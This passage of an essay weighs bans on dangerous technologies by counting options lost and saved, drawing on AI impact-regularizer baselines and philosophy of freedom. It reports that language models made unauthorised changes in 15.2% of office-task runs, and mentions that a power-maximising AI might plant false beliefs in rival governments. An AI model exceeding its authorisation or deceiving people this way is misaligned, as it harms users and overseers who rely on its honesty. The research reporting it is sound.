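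That paper also found a fault in the stepwise baseline. A system opens the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The system is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase breaks by default, so the system gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to using inaction from the start as the baseline, which gives the system a reason to close the door but can also bring back harmful offsetting. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed such penalties in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* and concluded that no existing baseline allowed good offsetting while preventing the harmful kind.

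Later researchers have still used the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines it with a penalty for negative changes only. Some recent tests of language models don't use a counterfactual. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks, such as forwarding an email or moving a meeting, and compared each change they made with a list of what the user had authorised. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. A list of permissions is easier to check than a forecast, but it only shows whether someone had the right to close an option, not how many options the closure saved.

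### When doing nothing means disaster

The 2018 paper ends with a problem for the stepwise baseline. Suppose a system is driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. If the system spills coffee in the car, it receives no penalty, because the crash would have spilled the coffee too. The researchers suggest using "following the road" as the baseline, but add that such a baseline is hard to define without knowing the task.

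Lindner and colleagues raise the same problem using the example of a car on a highway, and argue that a baseline should represent a safe course of action. In the 2020 paper, by contrast, the baseline is meant to be whatever happens by default, good or bad, because the system is not responsible for outcomes it did not cause. Net option accounting has to use the default baseline. If the baseline were a world in which everyone handles the deadly technology safely, a ban would prevent nothing and earn no credit. But an assessor who uses the default will leave some real losses uncounted.

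The uncounted losses become very large if the assessor assumes a catastrophe. Suppose people have 1,000 options, all certain to disappear next year unless a closure goes ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a hazard of 1, the break-even share from the previous section is 99%, so the closure could remove 990 of the options and still show no loss. Nearly all of that loss goes uncounted because the catastrophe would have destroyed the options anyway. At the earlier hazard of 0.1% a year, the share was only 9%. Anyone who wants a sweeping closure therefore has a reason to exaggerate the danger, as some sellers of carbon offsets have done with deforestation.

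*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses such a baseline in its test for catastrophe. The test compares an AI system's results with two values. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the system. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences, as if everything people had built up were gone. A result is η-catastrophic if it lies at least a fraction η of the way down from the baseline value to the orthogonal value.

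In one example from Marklund and colleagues, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 is halfway to catastrophe. If the baseline value were also 0, the same 3.9 would count as a benefit. They say their definition is meaningful only when the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value. They measure value rather than options, but an option account has the same weakness. If the baseline is ruin, no closure can make matters worse, so the account cannot detect a catastrophic one. An assessor can partly guard against this by reporting how many options the closure would leave, as well as the difference from the baseline.

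### Choosing a baseline for a ban

The status quo is the easiest baseline to observe. But if it means the options people had on the day before the ban, it gives the ban no credit for the losses it prevents, and it counts every option that would have disappeared anyway as a loss caused by the ban. Like the system that took the sushi, a government that used this baseline to judge all its decisions would have a reason to stop other people from changing anything irreversibly.

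"No action" includes the danger, but it is harder to define for a government than for a simulated robot. If it meant the government stopped everything it does, including policing and inspecting laboratories, the result would be a disaster, as with the car. It is more sensible to assume that the government carries on with its existing plans but without the ban. The assessor then has to predict what everyone else would do. The ban in the earlier example, on 50 of 1,000 options, gained about 4,000 option-years, but it gains only about 420 if other governments would otherwise have imposed the same ban ten years later.

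The credit for a closure also depends on when the account starts. Suppose a government funds the development of a deadly technology and later bans it. The ban earns full credit if it is compared with a world in which the government does everything except ban the technology. It saves nothing compared with a world in which the government never acted, because the technology might not exist there. Full credit is reasonable if an earlier entry in the account counts the creation of the danger against the government. But if the account starts on the day of the ban, the government gets credit for removing the danger without being charged for creating it.

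An early starting date is a poor choice when a closure is old. Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency* that reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. An assessor who asks whether to lift a fifty-year-old ban should therefore compare lifting it with keeping it from now on, rather than with a world that never had it.

The best available alternative is a more demanding baseline. Richens and colleagues note that a medical researcher may compare a drug with a placebo but compare a negligent decision with standard care. If half of patients recover untreated, 70% recover with a new drug and 80% recover with standard care, the drug is a benefit compared with no treatment but a harm compared with standard care. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), whether something counts as harm likewise depends on a default that varies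 with the context. Similarly, a total ban may save options compared with no action but lose them compared with a narrower closure that removes most of the danger.

However, any policy other than the best alternative shows a loss when compared with it, even a policy that does a great deal of good. Marklund and colleagues object to judging AI systems against the best possible result for this reason, because the comparison cannot distinguish a harmful system from one that is merely imperfect. The best alternative is therefore a poor baseline for deciding whether a closure is a catastrophe, but it is the right comparison for deciding whether to adopt the closure.

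With signed differences, an assessor can use the same figures to compare policies with no action and to rank them against each other. If a ban gains 5 options compared with no action and a licensing scheme gains 7, the ban is 2 behind the scheme, and it stays 2 behind if both are measured from another common baseline. Changing the baseline can change which policies show a gain, but not their order. Under rules that count only decreases or use absolute differences, it can change the order too. The comparison also needs alternatives that people would really carry out. If the alternative were that every laboratory voluntarily avoided all mistakes, any ban would look like a loss, because the alternative would remove the danger without closing any options.

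## What counts as one option, and whether counting can be neutral

Every calculation so far has assumed a number of options, such as 1,000, with no method for counting them. Counting looks neutral because an assessor who only counts options does not have to say which are better. A theorem from welfare economics partly supports this idea but also exposes a weakness in it.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank sets of options by how much freedom of choice they offer. They started from three axioms, or basic conditions that such a ranking should satisfy:

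- No choice: all sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them leaves anything to choose.
- Expansion: two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare.

Only one consistent ranking satisfies all three, and it puts the set with more options first. To see why, take four options, a, b, c and d. The no-choice axiom makes {a} equal to {c}, so by independence, adding b to both makes {a, b} equal to {b, c}. Similarly, {b} equals {d}, and adding c to both makes {b, c} equal to {c, d}. So {a, b} equals {c, d}, though they share no options. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) extends the argument to sets of any finite size. For sets of different sizes, {a, b} ranks above {a} by expansion, so {a, b, c} ranks above {a, c} by independence, and so on.

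Pattanaik and Xu call the resulting principle "naive" and show why with an example that Garnett discusses in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*. Someone who can travel by blue car or train seems to have more freedom of choice than someone who can travel by blue car or red car, but each has two options. The problem comes from the independence axiom, because a red car adds less for a person who already has a blue car than for a person who has only a train.

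The theorem also covers only finite sets. A shopper can divide a budget in infinitely many ways, for example, so the options can't be counted. Barberà and colleagues report that Pattanaik and Xu later suggested measures such as volume for these cases. An assessor who uses volume still has to decide which dimensions to measure.

### Options that nobody wants

The economist Amartya Sen objected to the no-choice axiom. Suppose one person may only walk home from work, and another may only hop home on one leg. Each has a single option, so under the axiom they are equally free, which Sen thought absurd. He argued that judgements about freedom have to take account of what people prefer. The same reasoning counts against the expansion axiom, since permission to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk.

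An obvious fix is to leave worthless options out of the count. The political philosopher Peter Jones and the economist Robert Sugden tried this by calling an option significant if at least one reasonable person in the chooser's position would prefer it to everything else in the set. On their proposal, adding an option increases freedom if it is significant and otherwise makes no difference.

Jones and Sugden proved that this repair conflicts with the no-choice axiom. Walking is a significant addition to hopping, so {walk, hop} ranks above {hop}. The no-choice axiom ranks {hop} equal to {walk}. But hopping is an insignificant addition to walking, so {walk} ranks equal to {walk, hop}. Together, these rankings place {walk, hop} above itself, which is a contradiction.

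Pattanaik and Xu later avoided this problem by counting only the options that some reasonable person would rate best. {hop} and {walk, hop} then both score 1, because walking replaces hopping in the count instead of adding to it.

Counting only the options that reasonable people might choose makes a ban on a deadly technology easier to justify. Few reasonable people would choose to kill everyone, so losing that use would not count against the ban, and only the loss of the technology's other uses would. But the assessor has to decide whose preferences are reasonable. A government could treat its critics' wishes as unreasonable and take away what they want without recording any lost options.

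### Measuring freedom as such

The philosopher Ian Carter defends a measure of freedom that ignores the worth of particular options. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021), he distinguishes two kinds of value in freedom. Its specific value comes from what a person is free to do, such as practising a religion. Its non-specific value is the value of being free, whatever the options are. *The Freedom of Future People* (Schmidt, 2023) repeats Carter's comparison with money, which people value partly because it will help them get whatever they turn out to want later.

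Carter argues that if freedom has non-specific value, it must make sense to ask how much of it someone has without first asking how good their options are. A measure that weights options by their worth would instead measure health, pleasure or whatever else makes them worth having. This partly answers Sen, because although hopping home may be worthless, a person can still do it and may one day have a reason to.

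Matthew Kramer, another philosopher of freedom, proposes a compromise that multiplies the physical extent of the actions open to a person by factors that reflect the value of those actions. Carter is not persuaded, because those factors still depend on the worth of particular options. The simple form of net option accounting fits Carter's view, since it gives every option equal weight.

Hillel Steiner, who taught Carter, proposed an early formula for overall freedom. It starts from a list of actions, of which a person is free to take n and unfree to take m. The person's freedom is

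n / (n + m)

Someone who is free to take 30 of 40 listed actions scores 0.75. Steiner counts a person as unfree to do something only if other people make it physically impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains that a robber who demands "your money or your life" does not remove the victim's freedom to refuse, although carrying out the threat would remove many other freedoms.

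Most laws work by threatening a penalty, so on this view they seem to take away almost nothing. Carter's solution is to count the combinations of actions a person could perform. If the penalty is prison, someone could break the law or spend next summer travelling, but might not be able to do both. A ban enforced by punishment therefore removes some combinations that include the banned action, whereas destroying the equipment needed for the action removes the action itself.

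Carter also considers how likely other people are to prevent each combination. This makes the measure similar to a count of expected options, and suggests that a danger can reduce freedom before it causes any harm. Schmidt, drawing on the philosopher Maria Paola Ferretti, imagines someone whose partner plans to play Russian roulette on them while they sleep, at some point in the year. That person already has less freedom, because they are less likely to be able to carry out their plans. If so, a closure that reduces the risk of extinction benefits people now living, even if the disaster would never have happened.

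### Variety and number

Garnett argues that a state that wants to be neutral between its citizens' ways of life should give some weight to how many options they have. He considers two objections, the first being that variety is what matters.

One reason to value freedom as such is that people make mistakes about what is good for them. Someone who is sure that a blue car is best may be wrong, and having a train as the alternative protects against that mistake better than having a red car. A choice among 500 identical cans of Coke is hardly better than a choice among 50. A state that allows only heterosexual marriage but prints the licences in many fonts gives its citizens many options with very little variety.

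Carter replied that a measure of physical action would usually track variety. A second brand of washing powder adds little, because its buyer could already wash clothes with the first. Kramer pointed out that this conflicts with Carter's own formula, which counts combinations and so counts washing clothes once for each brand. Carter conceded that the formula was probably at fault. Garnett adds a case that would remain a problem even if Carter corrected the formula. A list of fifty different wines offers more variety than a list of fifty merlots, but drinking a chianti has much the same physical effects as drinking a merlot, so the physical measure would miss the difference.

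Garnett nevertheless keeps number as part of the measure, because judgements of variety depend on how people classify things. A choice between becoming a poet and a pitcher seems wider than one between two baseball positions, pitcher and shortstop. Someone who sorted careers by first letter would disagree, since "poet" and "pitcher" both start with "p". How people sort careers depends on their practical interests, so a measure based only on variety would build those interests in. Garnett therefore recommends combining the value of particular options, their variety and their number, and giving number more weight when the reasons for neutrality are stronger.

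Judgements of variety may still be less controversial than judgements of value. In one of Garnett's examples, two people agree that a choice between two packets of contraceptives is narrower than a choice between a contraceptive and an abortion, even though they may disagree completely about which choice is more valuable to have. An assessor could therefore limit the account's reliance on value judgements by grouping similar options together, though the grouping would still require judgement.

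The other objection is more basic, because it applies to number as well. Robert Sugden argued in 2003 that nobody can measure opportunity without first dividing it into options, and that any division that isn't arbitrary has to reflect what people normally want to choose, which biases it against people who want something original. Carter's physical units are open to the same objection. Sugden asked "why privilege physics?" when a biologist or an artist would divide up the same events differently.

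Carter answers by separating three ideas. A concept is value-free if its definition contains no ethical terms, value-neutral to the extent that it does not favour one ethical position over others, and value-independent if people can justify it without appealing to ethics. Carter wants a value-free measure of freedom but is willing to give ethical reasons for choosing it. Garnett thinks this reply may misread Sugden, whose point was that respecting originality requires more neutrality than any measure can provide. Garnett instead answers that people value opportunity for particular reasons, and that those reasons help determine which kind of opportunity to measure. This shifts the dispute from whether measurement is possible to which measure is best.

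That seems right, but it is of limited help to an assessor. People can agree that some measure is justified and still disagree about the number it should produce, and Garnett does not say how to combine the three parts. Sugden's worry is especially serious for permanent closures, because a permanent ban on a technology also removes uses that no one has thought of yet, and no one can list those.

### One ban, two counts

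Individuation, the rule for where one option ends and another begins, can change a gain into a loss. Suppose a ban on dangerous work with pathogens removes 5 of the 100 kinds of activity on an assessor's list. With a hazard of 0.1% a year and a discount factor of 0.99, as in the earlier example, the break-even share is about 9%. The ban removes only 5%, so it counts as a gain.

Another assessor counts separate procedures instead, and finds 40 in each of the 5 banned kinds of activity and 10 in each of the other 95.

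| | By kind of activity | By procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Options before the ban | 100 | 1,150 |
| Options removed | 5 | 200 |
| Share removed | 5% | 17.4% |
| Discounted total with the ban | 9,500 | 95,000 |
| Discounted total without it | 9,099 | 104,641 |
| Net option account | +401 | −9,641 |

The assessors agree about the danger and about what the ban forbids, and neither has made a mistake in arithmetic. The sign changes because the second list divides the banned work more finely than everything else. Here, dividing it about 1.9 times as finely is enough to change the sign. If the second assessor had counted everything more finely, finding 40 procedures in every kind of activity, the share removed would still be 5%.

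Such differences could easily arise without dishonesty. Microbiologists know many distinctions within their work that an outsider would miss, so they would tend to see a larger loss. An official who wants the ban could list "pathogen research" as a single item. This is one way a prior opinion about a closure can enter the count and make the reasoning circular.

Counting combinations has an even larger effect. Ten actions that a person can perform or omit in any mixture give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Removing one action leaves 512. An assessor who counted combinations would record a loss of half of all options whenever a ban removed one freely combinable action, however many others were left. With the same discount factor, the hazard would have to be above 1% a year to justify that loss. Killing everyone, by contrast, adds very few combinations because nothing else can follow it, so nearly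 all the recorded loss from the ban would come from the technology's harmless uses.

Counting in physical units could have the opposite result. Schmidt notes that Carter distinguishes freedoms by the regions of space and time a person's body can occupy. Laboratory work needs little room, so banning it might barely reduce measured freedom, even if the work would have led to an important vaccine.

An assessor can test for this problem by repeating the calculation with several reasonable lists. If the ban shows a net gain on every list, the choice of list does not matter much. If it shows a gain on some and a loss on others, the assessor has to explain why one list is better, which usually means judging which differences are important.

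### Why extinction is a more robust case

Human extinction leaves zero human options on any list, whether an assessor counts activities, procedures or combinations. Schmidt quotes Bruce Tonn, who wrote in 2009 that after premature extinction "there are no options at all for future generations".

Suppose everyone will die at once unless a closure goes ahead. Any count then gives zero options without the closure and more than zero with it, provided the closure leaves people something to do. The assessor can compare the two outcomes without weighing one kind of option against another, using only the convention that any non-empty set ranks above an empty one. Barberà and colleagues describe the economist Clemens Puppe's use of this convention.

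If extinction is possible but not certain, how options are divided matters again, but only on one side of the comparison. The danger threatens all options alike, so the expected share it destroys depends on the hazard and the discount factor, not on how the options are divided. Assessors can disagree only about the share that the closure removes, and this disagreement matters less as the hazard rises. If the hazard is 1% a year instead of 0.1%, an assessor would have to divide the banned pathogen work about 19 times as finely as everything else before the gain became a loss.

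Partial disasters are harder to assess because the way options are divided affects both the number removed and the number saved. The closure in the previous section removed 5 options and protected 50 others from a disaster. If the disaster has a 20% chance of happening, the closure saves 10 expected options, for a net gain of 5. Splitting each of the 5 removed options into four turns this into a net loss of 10. Splitting each of the 50 threatened options into four as well restores the gain. Even if the disaster were certain, the result would still depend on how options are divided, because the disaster would destroy only some of the items on the list.

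Many global catastrophes would be partial in this sense. Schmidt points out that a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic might leave survivors who are too few, or in conditions too bad, to recover for a long time. An assessor would have to compare the survivors' options with those the closure removed, and the result would again depend on the list.

Even for extinction, the result assumes that no option has negative weight. Someone who gave negative weight to the power to torture, for example, might conclude that some futures have a negative total, which would make them worse than an empty future.

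### Whether liberty can only change hands

Steiner holds that the total freedom of a group never changes, so people can only gain freedom that others lose. If that is true, a ban cannot give people more freedom overall, and the credit it gets for preventing larger losses would seem to be an illusion.

The argument starts from the physical things an action requires. Garner (2006) explains in *Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* that Steiner thinks a person is free to act only if they possess those things or would be able to. If somebody else has them, the person is unfree. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* illustrates the idea with the 1990 men's singles at Wimbledon. Becker and McEnroe were both free to compete, but they could not both be free to win. In Steiner's view, a fully specified action is open to only one person at a time.

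Some closures do transfer freedom from one party to another. When inspectors take over a laboratory, they gain the control over equipment that its owners lose. But it is hard to believe that every change in freedom is a transfer. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* considers the abolition of slavery in the United States, which freed about 12% of the population. The question of what the slave-owners lost complicates the case. *Responding to Zwolinski on Freedom* replies that they lost a power to restrict others rather than liberty. This avoids subtracting their loss, but only by building a moral distinction into the definition of liberty.

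Carter rejects Steiner's claim without relying on that distinction. In the interview with Costella, he argues that a group's total freedom can change with its property rules, scarcity, how willing its members are to cooperate, and how much they consume. For instance, people who share a tool may all be able to do more than if each tried to keep it from the others.

Extinction is an even clearer counterexample. Steiner's argument assumes that if one person lacks control of something, another person has it. If everyone dies, nobody has it, so the total falls to zero. Schmidt makes the related point that the case against a fixed total is even more obvious when population size can change.

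Steiner's ratio also gives strange results as people die. The last survivor of a plague would score 1, or perfect freedom, because the formula counts only obstacles created by other people. After that person's death the ratio would be 0/0, which is undefined. Net option accounting avoids the problem because it counts losses from any cause.

A defender of Steiner could say that his claim applies only to a fixed group of living people. The claim would then be consistent with extinction, but the defender could no longer use it to show that a ban that keeps people alive merely redistributes freedom.

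### Whose options count

If only living people's options count, what they lose through extinction is whatever they could have done in the rest of their lives. The loss is much larger if future people's options count too. Schmidt argues that they should count, because the reasons for valuing freedom will still apply to future people. They will change their minds, learn from experiments in how to live, and probably want lives very different from ours.

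Giving more options to people who will exist anyway is different from creating more people who have options. Schmidt assumes that there is some reason to do both if the aim is to promote freedom. But if the aim is to respect people's freedom, there is no reason to create someone merely because they would be free. On that view, preventing extinction gets much less credit, since people who are never born have no freedom to violate. Schmidt also gives extra weight to gains for people who have little freedom, which those gains would not get in a plain total.

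Animals' options might count too. Schmidt leaves them out of this paper but has argued elsewhere that animals' freedom matters. If their options are included, human extinction no longer reduces the total to zero, and some wild species would have more room. The assessor would then have to compare a person's choice of career with a fox's choice of territory, which isn't necessary if extinction leaves no options at all.

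AI systems that outlived humanity would cause the same difficulty if they could make choices that matter morally. Some people go further and argue that preferring human options is arbitrary, because every generation dies and is replaced, so the present one is only choosing what kind of successors to have. Delaying advanced AI is not neutral either, because the technology might have greatly extended the lives of people now alive.

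This argument is right that limiting the account to human options is a value judgement, since counting options can't determine whose options should count. But the judgement that humanity's survival matters is very widely shared, so relying on it is compatible with being value-light. Preserving humanity is also the more reversible choice, because humanity can still create AI successors later, whereas successors that replaced humanity might be unable or unwilling to bring it back.

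The critics can answer that this leaves humans to decide whether the successors will ever exist, which is the preference they objected to. The asymmetry supports waiting only while people can still change their minds, so it doesn't support a permanent ban on creating AI successors, which would remove the later choice.

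## Whether the reasoning is circular

An assessor seems to argue in a circle if they define a catastrophe as a large permanent loss of options and then excuse a ban because it prevents a catastrophe. This objection can mean that the definition relies on itself, that the forecast of disaster rests on a dislike of the technology, or that the calculation has no end, because the options a ban saves may destroy others in turn. An account can have any one of these problems without the others.

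### When the definition is circular

The definition would be circular if it defined a catastrophe as a large loss of options that doesn't prevent a catastrophe. To apply that definition to a ban, we would already need to know whether the disaster the ban prevents is a catastrophe, which would depend on whether that disaster prevents some further catastrophe.

Net option accounting does not need the exception. Its estimates with and without the ban use the same list and the same unit, and the word "catastrophe" comes in only afterwards, as a name for a large negative balance. Similarly, it is not circular for a shop owner to accept the cost of buying stock because of the money it will bring in.

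The reasoning becomes circular again if the assessor uses the verdict to choose which losses to count. Suppose a ban removes 50 options and saves an expected 20, a net loss of 30. An official who supports the ban says that the 50 should not count, because giving up a catastrophic power is no real loss, and the result becomes a gain of 20. The official can say the same about whatever a ban removes, so every ban that saves any options would show a gain. Leaving out options that no reasonable person would want has a similar effect, unless the assessor leaves them out of both the options removed and the options saved.

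### The same dispute about freedom

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that when other people limit someone's choices, what that person then does is involuntary only if the others had no right to act as they did. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick explains justice as the absence of restrictions on freedom, and then freedom as the absence of violations of rights. Dominiak (2018), in *Libertarianism, Freedom and the Problem of Circularity*, quotes Cohen calling this "a tight definitional circle".

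In Cohen's example, a farmer named Fred fences off land that Victor has a right to cross. Another farmer, Giles, fences off land that William has been crossing only because Giles did not mind. By Nozick's definition, Fred forces Victor to go another way but Giles does not force William, although the fences are equally impassable. Cohen thought it obvious that both farmers force the walkers to change their route.

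*Against Moralized Freedom*, an essay by a libertarian who rejects the definition, adds the case of a justly imprisoned criminal. Nobody has violated the prisoner's rights, so by this definition the prisoner is still free. The essay also explains that libertarians who accept the definition argue in a circle if they defend property rights as protecting freedom, because freedom then only means being able to do what one has a right to do.

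Wysocki (2018), in *Freedom and Property Rights*, finds that libertarians switch between two meanings of "freedom". They say property makes owners freer, meaning that nobody stops owners from using their things. They also say it takes no freedom from anyone else, meaning that other people had no right to use those things. Either meaning is consistent when used alone, but using both produces a gain with no matching loss. The official in the example above made the same switch by counting saved options if they were merely possible, but removed options only if people ought to have had them.

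Wysocki's remedy is to define freedom as what people can do without anyone preventing them. Libertarians would then admit that property gives owners some freedom and takes some from everyone else, but argue that the result is just. Similarly, an assessor can count the deadly technology as a lost option and still recommend banning it.

Some philosophers accept that the argument is circular but keep the definition. Bader, in *Liberty and justice*, grants that people with any theory of justice could use it. Someone who wanted to enforce equal wealth could define freedom by egalitarian rights, so that stopping people from giving their money away would not reduce their freedom. The definition therefore cannot support one theory against another. Bader still finds it useful for marking out the choices others must respect, and *Moralizing Liberty* defends the same kind of definition, partly by answering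 the objection about the prisoner. This defence is of little use to an option account, which treats freedom as something to increase, because Bader thinks that purpose requires a definition that leaves rights out.

Dominiak answers Cohen more directly. Giles owns the land, so he has no duty to leave it open. If the fence forced William to walk further, William's extra effort would be involuntary, and libertarians hold that making someone act involuntarily violates their rights. Giles would then have a duty not to build the fence, which contradicts the first premise. But Cohen can reject the libertarian premise that the contradiction depends on, and say that Giles forces William to take another route and is entitled to do so.

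A variation by the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, which Dominiak quotes, is harder for Cohen to answer. Each farmer puts a gate in the fence and sells the walker a key. Victor, unlike William, can claim the money back, because Fred charged him for something he already had a right to. A plain description of the two fences does not explain this difference, so Cohen needs a further principle to say which kinds of force make a payment invalid. Likewise, an assessor who counts options can show that both walkers lost a route, but needs a separate principle to say whether anyone wronged them.

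### Forecasts that follow from disapproval

Even with a sound definition, the estimates may come from the verdict they are meant to support. Someone who thinks a technology is wicked may forecast that it will do great harm, then cite the forecast as the reason for banning it. This can happen without any dishonesty or incentive to exaggerate.

Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto (2018), in *What is right is right*, describe a 2013 experiment by Liu and Ditto in which people read an essay arguing that capital punishment is either morally right or morally wrong. The essays did not mention deterrence, wrongful executions or any other effect, yet readers changed their minds about the effects. Those who came to see capital punishment as more moral believed it had more benefits and fewer drawbacks than they had thought before reading, and those who came to see it as less moral moved the other way. Because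 the experimenters varied only the moral argument, the result is good evidence that moral opinions can change factual beliefs, at least on a subject where people already have strong feelings.

People also tend to think that the riskier something is, the less benefit it has, although a technology can be both useful and dangerous. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, found this pattern in several areas, including health and economics, and with different ways of asking the questions. Its strength varied with cognitive reflection, roughly the tendency to check a first intuition.

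Experts' attitudes toward a technology may also bias their forecasts. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments in AI, with each person rating 15. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. They may know more, but the same difference would appear if they like AI more and people tend to think a technology they like is both safer and more useful.

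Asking forecasters to be objective may not be enough, because people do not always think they should be objective. In three studies reported in *Morality Justifies Motivated Reasoning*, people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that the evidence alone did not support.

To avoid circular reasoning, an assessor needs evidence that depends on the size of the danger, not on opinions of the technology. For work on pathogens, this could include records of past laboratory escapes, tests of how easily a strain spreads between animals, and a count of the laboratories able to make it. None of these gives the probability of extinction, which nobody has ever observed. The assessor has to estimate it by combining such evidence, and opinion can still affect how they do so.

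To guard against circularity, different people could estimate the parts without knowing which policy the result will support. The assessor could also say in advance which findings would lower the estimated hazard, and apply the same method to a technology they like. *Against Moralized Freedom* shows a similar openness to contrary evidence. It supports private property because it helps people direct their own lives, but would reconsider if private property really led to the oppression of workers.

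Both supporters and opponents of the ban should check the reasoning. Ringel and colleagues report a study in which liberals and conservatives judged arguments that had the same logical flaw. Liberals were more likely to notice the flaw when the conclusion was that tax increases harm the economy, and conservatives when the conclusion was that welfare programmes help the economy.

Heitzig and Potham see a similar risk in AI systems designed to increase human power. Faults in how developers train a system's world model or choose the goals it considers could make the model convenient but inaccurate. They call this "wishful thinking" and are especially concerned about the system's model of human behaviour. If that model wrongly predicted that people would misuse an option, the system could receive credit for removing it.

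### Options that destroy other options

Suppose option A has a 50% chance of destroying option B. If B survives, it has a 50% chance of destroying ten other options. Nothing threatens A. The table shows the expected number of options left at the end.

| | A | B | The ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No closure | 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Close A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Close B | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |

An assessor who looks only one step ahead deducts one option for closing A and credits half an option because B is now sure to survive A, for a net loss of 0.5. The full loss is 3, because saving B puts the ten in more danger. If B were a technology with four separate uses, each counted as an option, the one-step calculation would wrongly give a gain of 1, while the full calculation would give a loss of 1.5.

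The assessor can avoid circularity by starting at the end and working backwards. Leaving A aside, people finish with ten options if A has destroyed B. If B has survived, they can expect six, made up of B and half of the ten. B's survival therefore lowers the expected total by 4. One step earlier, closing A raises B's chance of survival by 50 percentage points, which lowers the expected total by 2, and removes A itself, which lowers it by 1, for a total loss of 3. The −4 is the one option B provides minus the five it is expected to destroy, so it involves no moral judgement of B.

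These figures assume that nobody closes B later. If people would certainly close B before it could do any harm, they would end with 11 options by leaving A open and 10 by closing it, so closing A would lose only A. The assessor therefore has to forecast later closures as well as later disasters.

Working backwards gives a definite answer if the assessor has a probability for each event, the sequence is finite and no situation ever recurs. Heitzig and Potham assume a finite sequence without repetition, for simplicity. An endless future has no last step to start from, but discounting can take its place. Let n(s) be the number of options people have in situation s, and V(s) the discounted total from then on. Then

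V(s) = n(s) + γ × the expected value of V(s′)

where s′ is the next situation. The assessor can guess every V, put the guesses into the right-hand side, and repeat the process with the results. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the error at least halves every 69 rounds. Any set of guesses leads to the same answer, even if situations recur, provided that the number of options has an upper limit.

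Without discounting, an endless account may have no answer. Totals of 950 options a year and 1,000 options a year both add up to infinity, and subtracting one infinity from another does not give a number. The same problem arises if options grow faster than the discount shrinks them, for example by 2% a year with a discount factor of 0.99. How an assessor combines the figures also matters. Heitzig and Potham's measure of long-term power takes this step-by-step form only for one value of its uncertainty-aversion parameter.

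### Two rivals who each want the other disarmed

Suppose two countries each have 100 options, including one weapon. Each weapon has a 20% chance of destroying all the other country's options, and an attack by one would not prevent an attack by the other. Each government can claim credit for disarming the other. Both claims can be right, even though each government says the other is the danger.

The table shows the expected total for the two countries together. In the last column, weapons deter attacks, so the chance that an armed country attacks a disarmed one rises to 60%.

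| | Risk stays at 20% | Risk to a disarmed country rises to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither disarmed | 160 | 160 |
| One disarmed | 179.2 | 139.6 |
| Both disarmed | 198 | 198 |

If the risk stays the same, disarming either country is a gain, and disarming both is better still. With deterrence, a government that counts only its own people's options still gains 20 by disarming its rival, but the two countries together lose 20.4. Even with deterrence, disarming both countries gains 38. An assessor should therefore count both countries' options and assess the two closures together as well as separately.

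The case is harder if each government would attack only because it expected an attack. If both expect peace, nobody attacks, so disarmament gives up two weapons and prevents no losses. If both expect war, they attack each other unless they have disarmed, so disarmament prevents all the losses from the war. Both forecasts are self-consistent, so the same closure has two possible balances. Working backwards does not settle which is right, because the governments decide at the same time and each decision depends on a forecast of the other. The assessor needs evidence of what the governments expect, but publishing a forecast of war could help cause a war.

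Heitzig and Potham note the general problem of predictions that affect what they predict. They have not studied how people influence one another's power, and they recommend combining game theory with evidence about how people behave. They also point out that an AI system using their measure might give people false beliefs about each other if the truth would lead to a worse outcome. It could, for example, reduce the danger between two rivals by wrongly convincing each that the other was peaceful.

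### The value judgements that remain

Even without the circularity, the account still depends on values, because the assessor needs a reason for wanting people to have more options. One of Ian Carter's reasons is that having more choices gives people more impact on the world. This is an awkward reason for supporting the ban, since no option would have more impact than the power to end humanity.

Love (2025), in *The Right to Freedom*, argues that no definition of freedom as non-interference can do everything its supporters want. A definition that relies on moral rights cannot serve as the foundation for those rights without circularity, while one that leaves them out conflicts with what people ordinarily mean by freedom. For example, an enslaved person might have more choices than they would have had otherwise, but would still be unfree.

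Love prefers to start from Immanuel Kant's right to direct one's own will and nobody else's. Love derives all other rights from it and argues that this is not circular, because the basic right does not presuppose them. On this view, preventing an assault takes no freedom from the attacker, so preventing someone from killing everyone would take none either. But rights of this kind never conflict and nobody trades them against one another, so a net account has nothing to subtract.

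The example of slavery also raises the question of how to count options that people have only because someone more powerful allows them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carter and others reply that such people are less free because they are more likely to face interference later. The philosopher Philip Pettit answers that a person is free only if others cannot interfere with impunity, however unlikely they are to do so. An assessor who agrees with Pettit would be much more critical of a ban that gave its inspectors unchecked power, even if they were expected to use it well.

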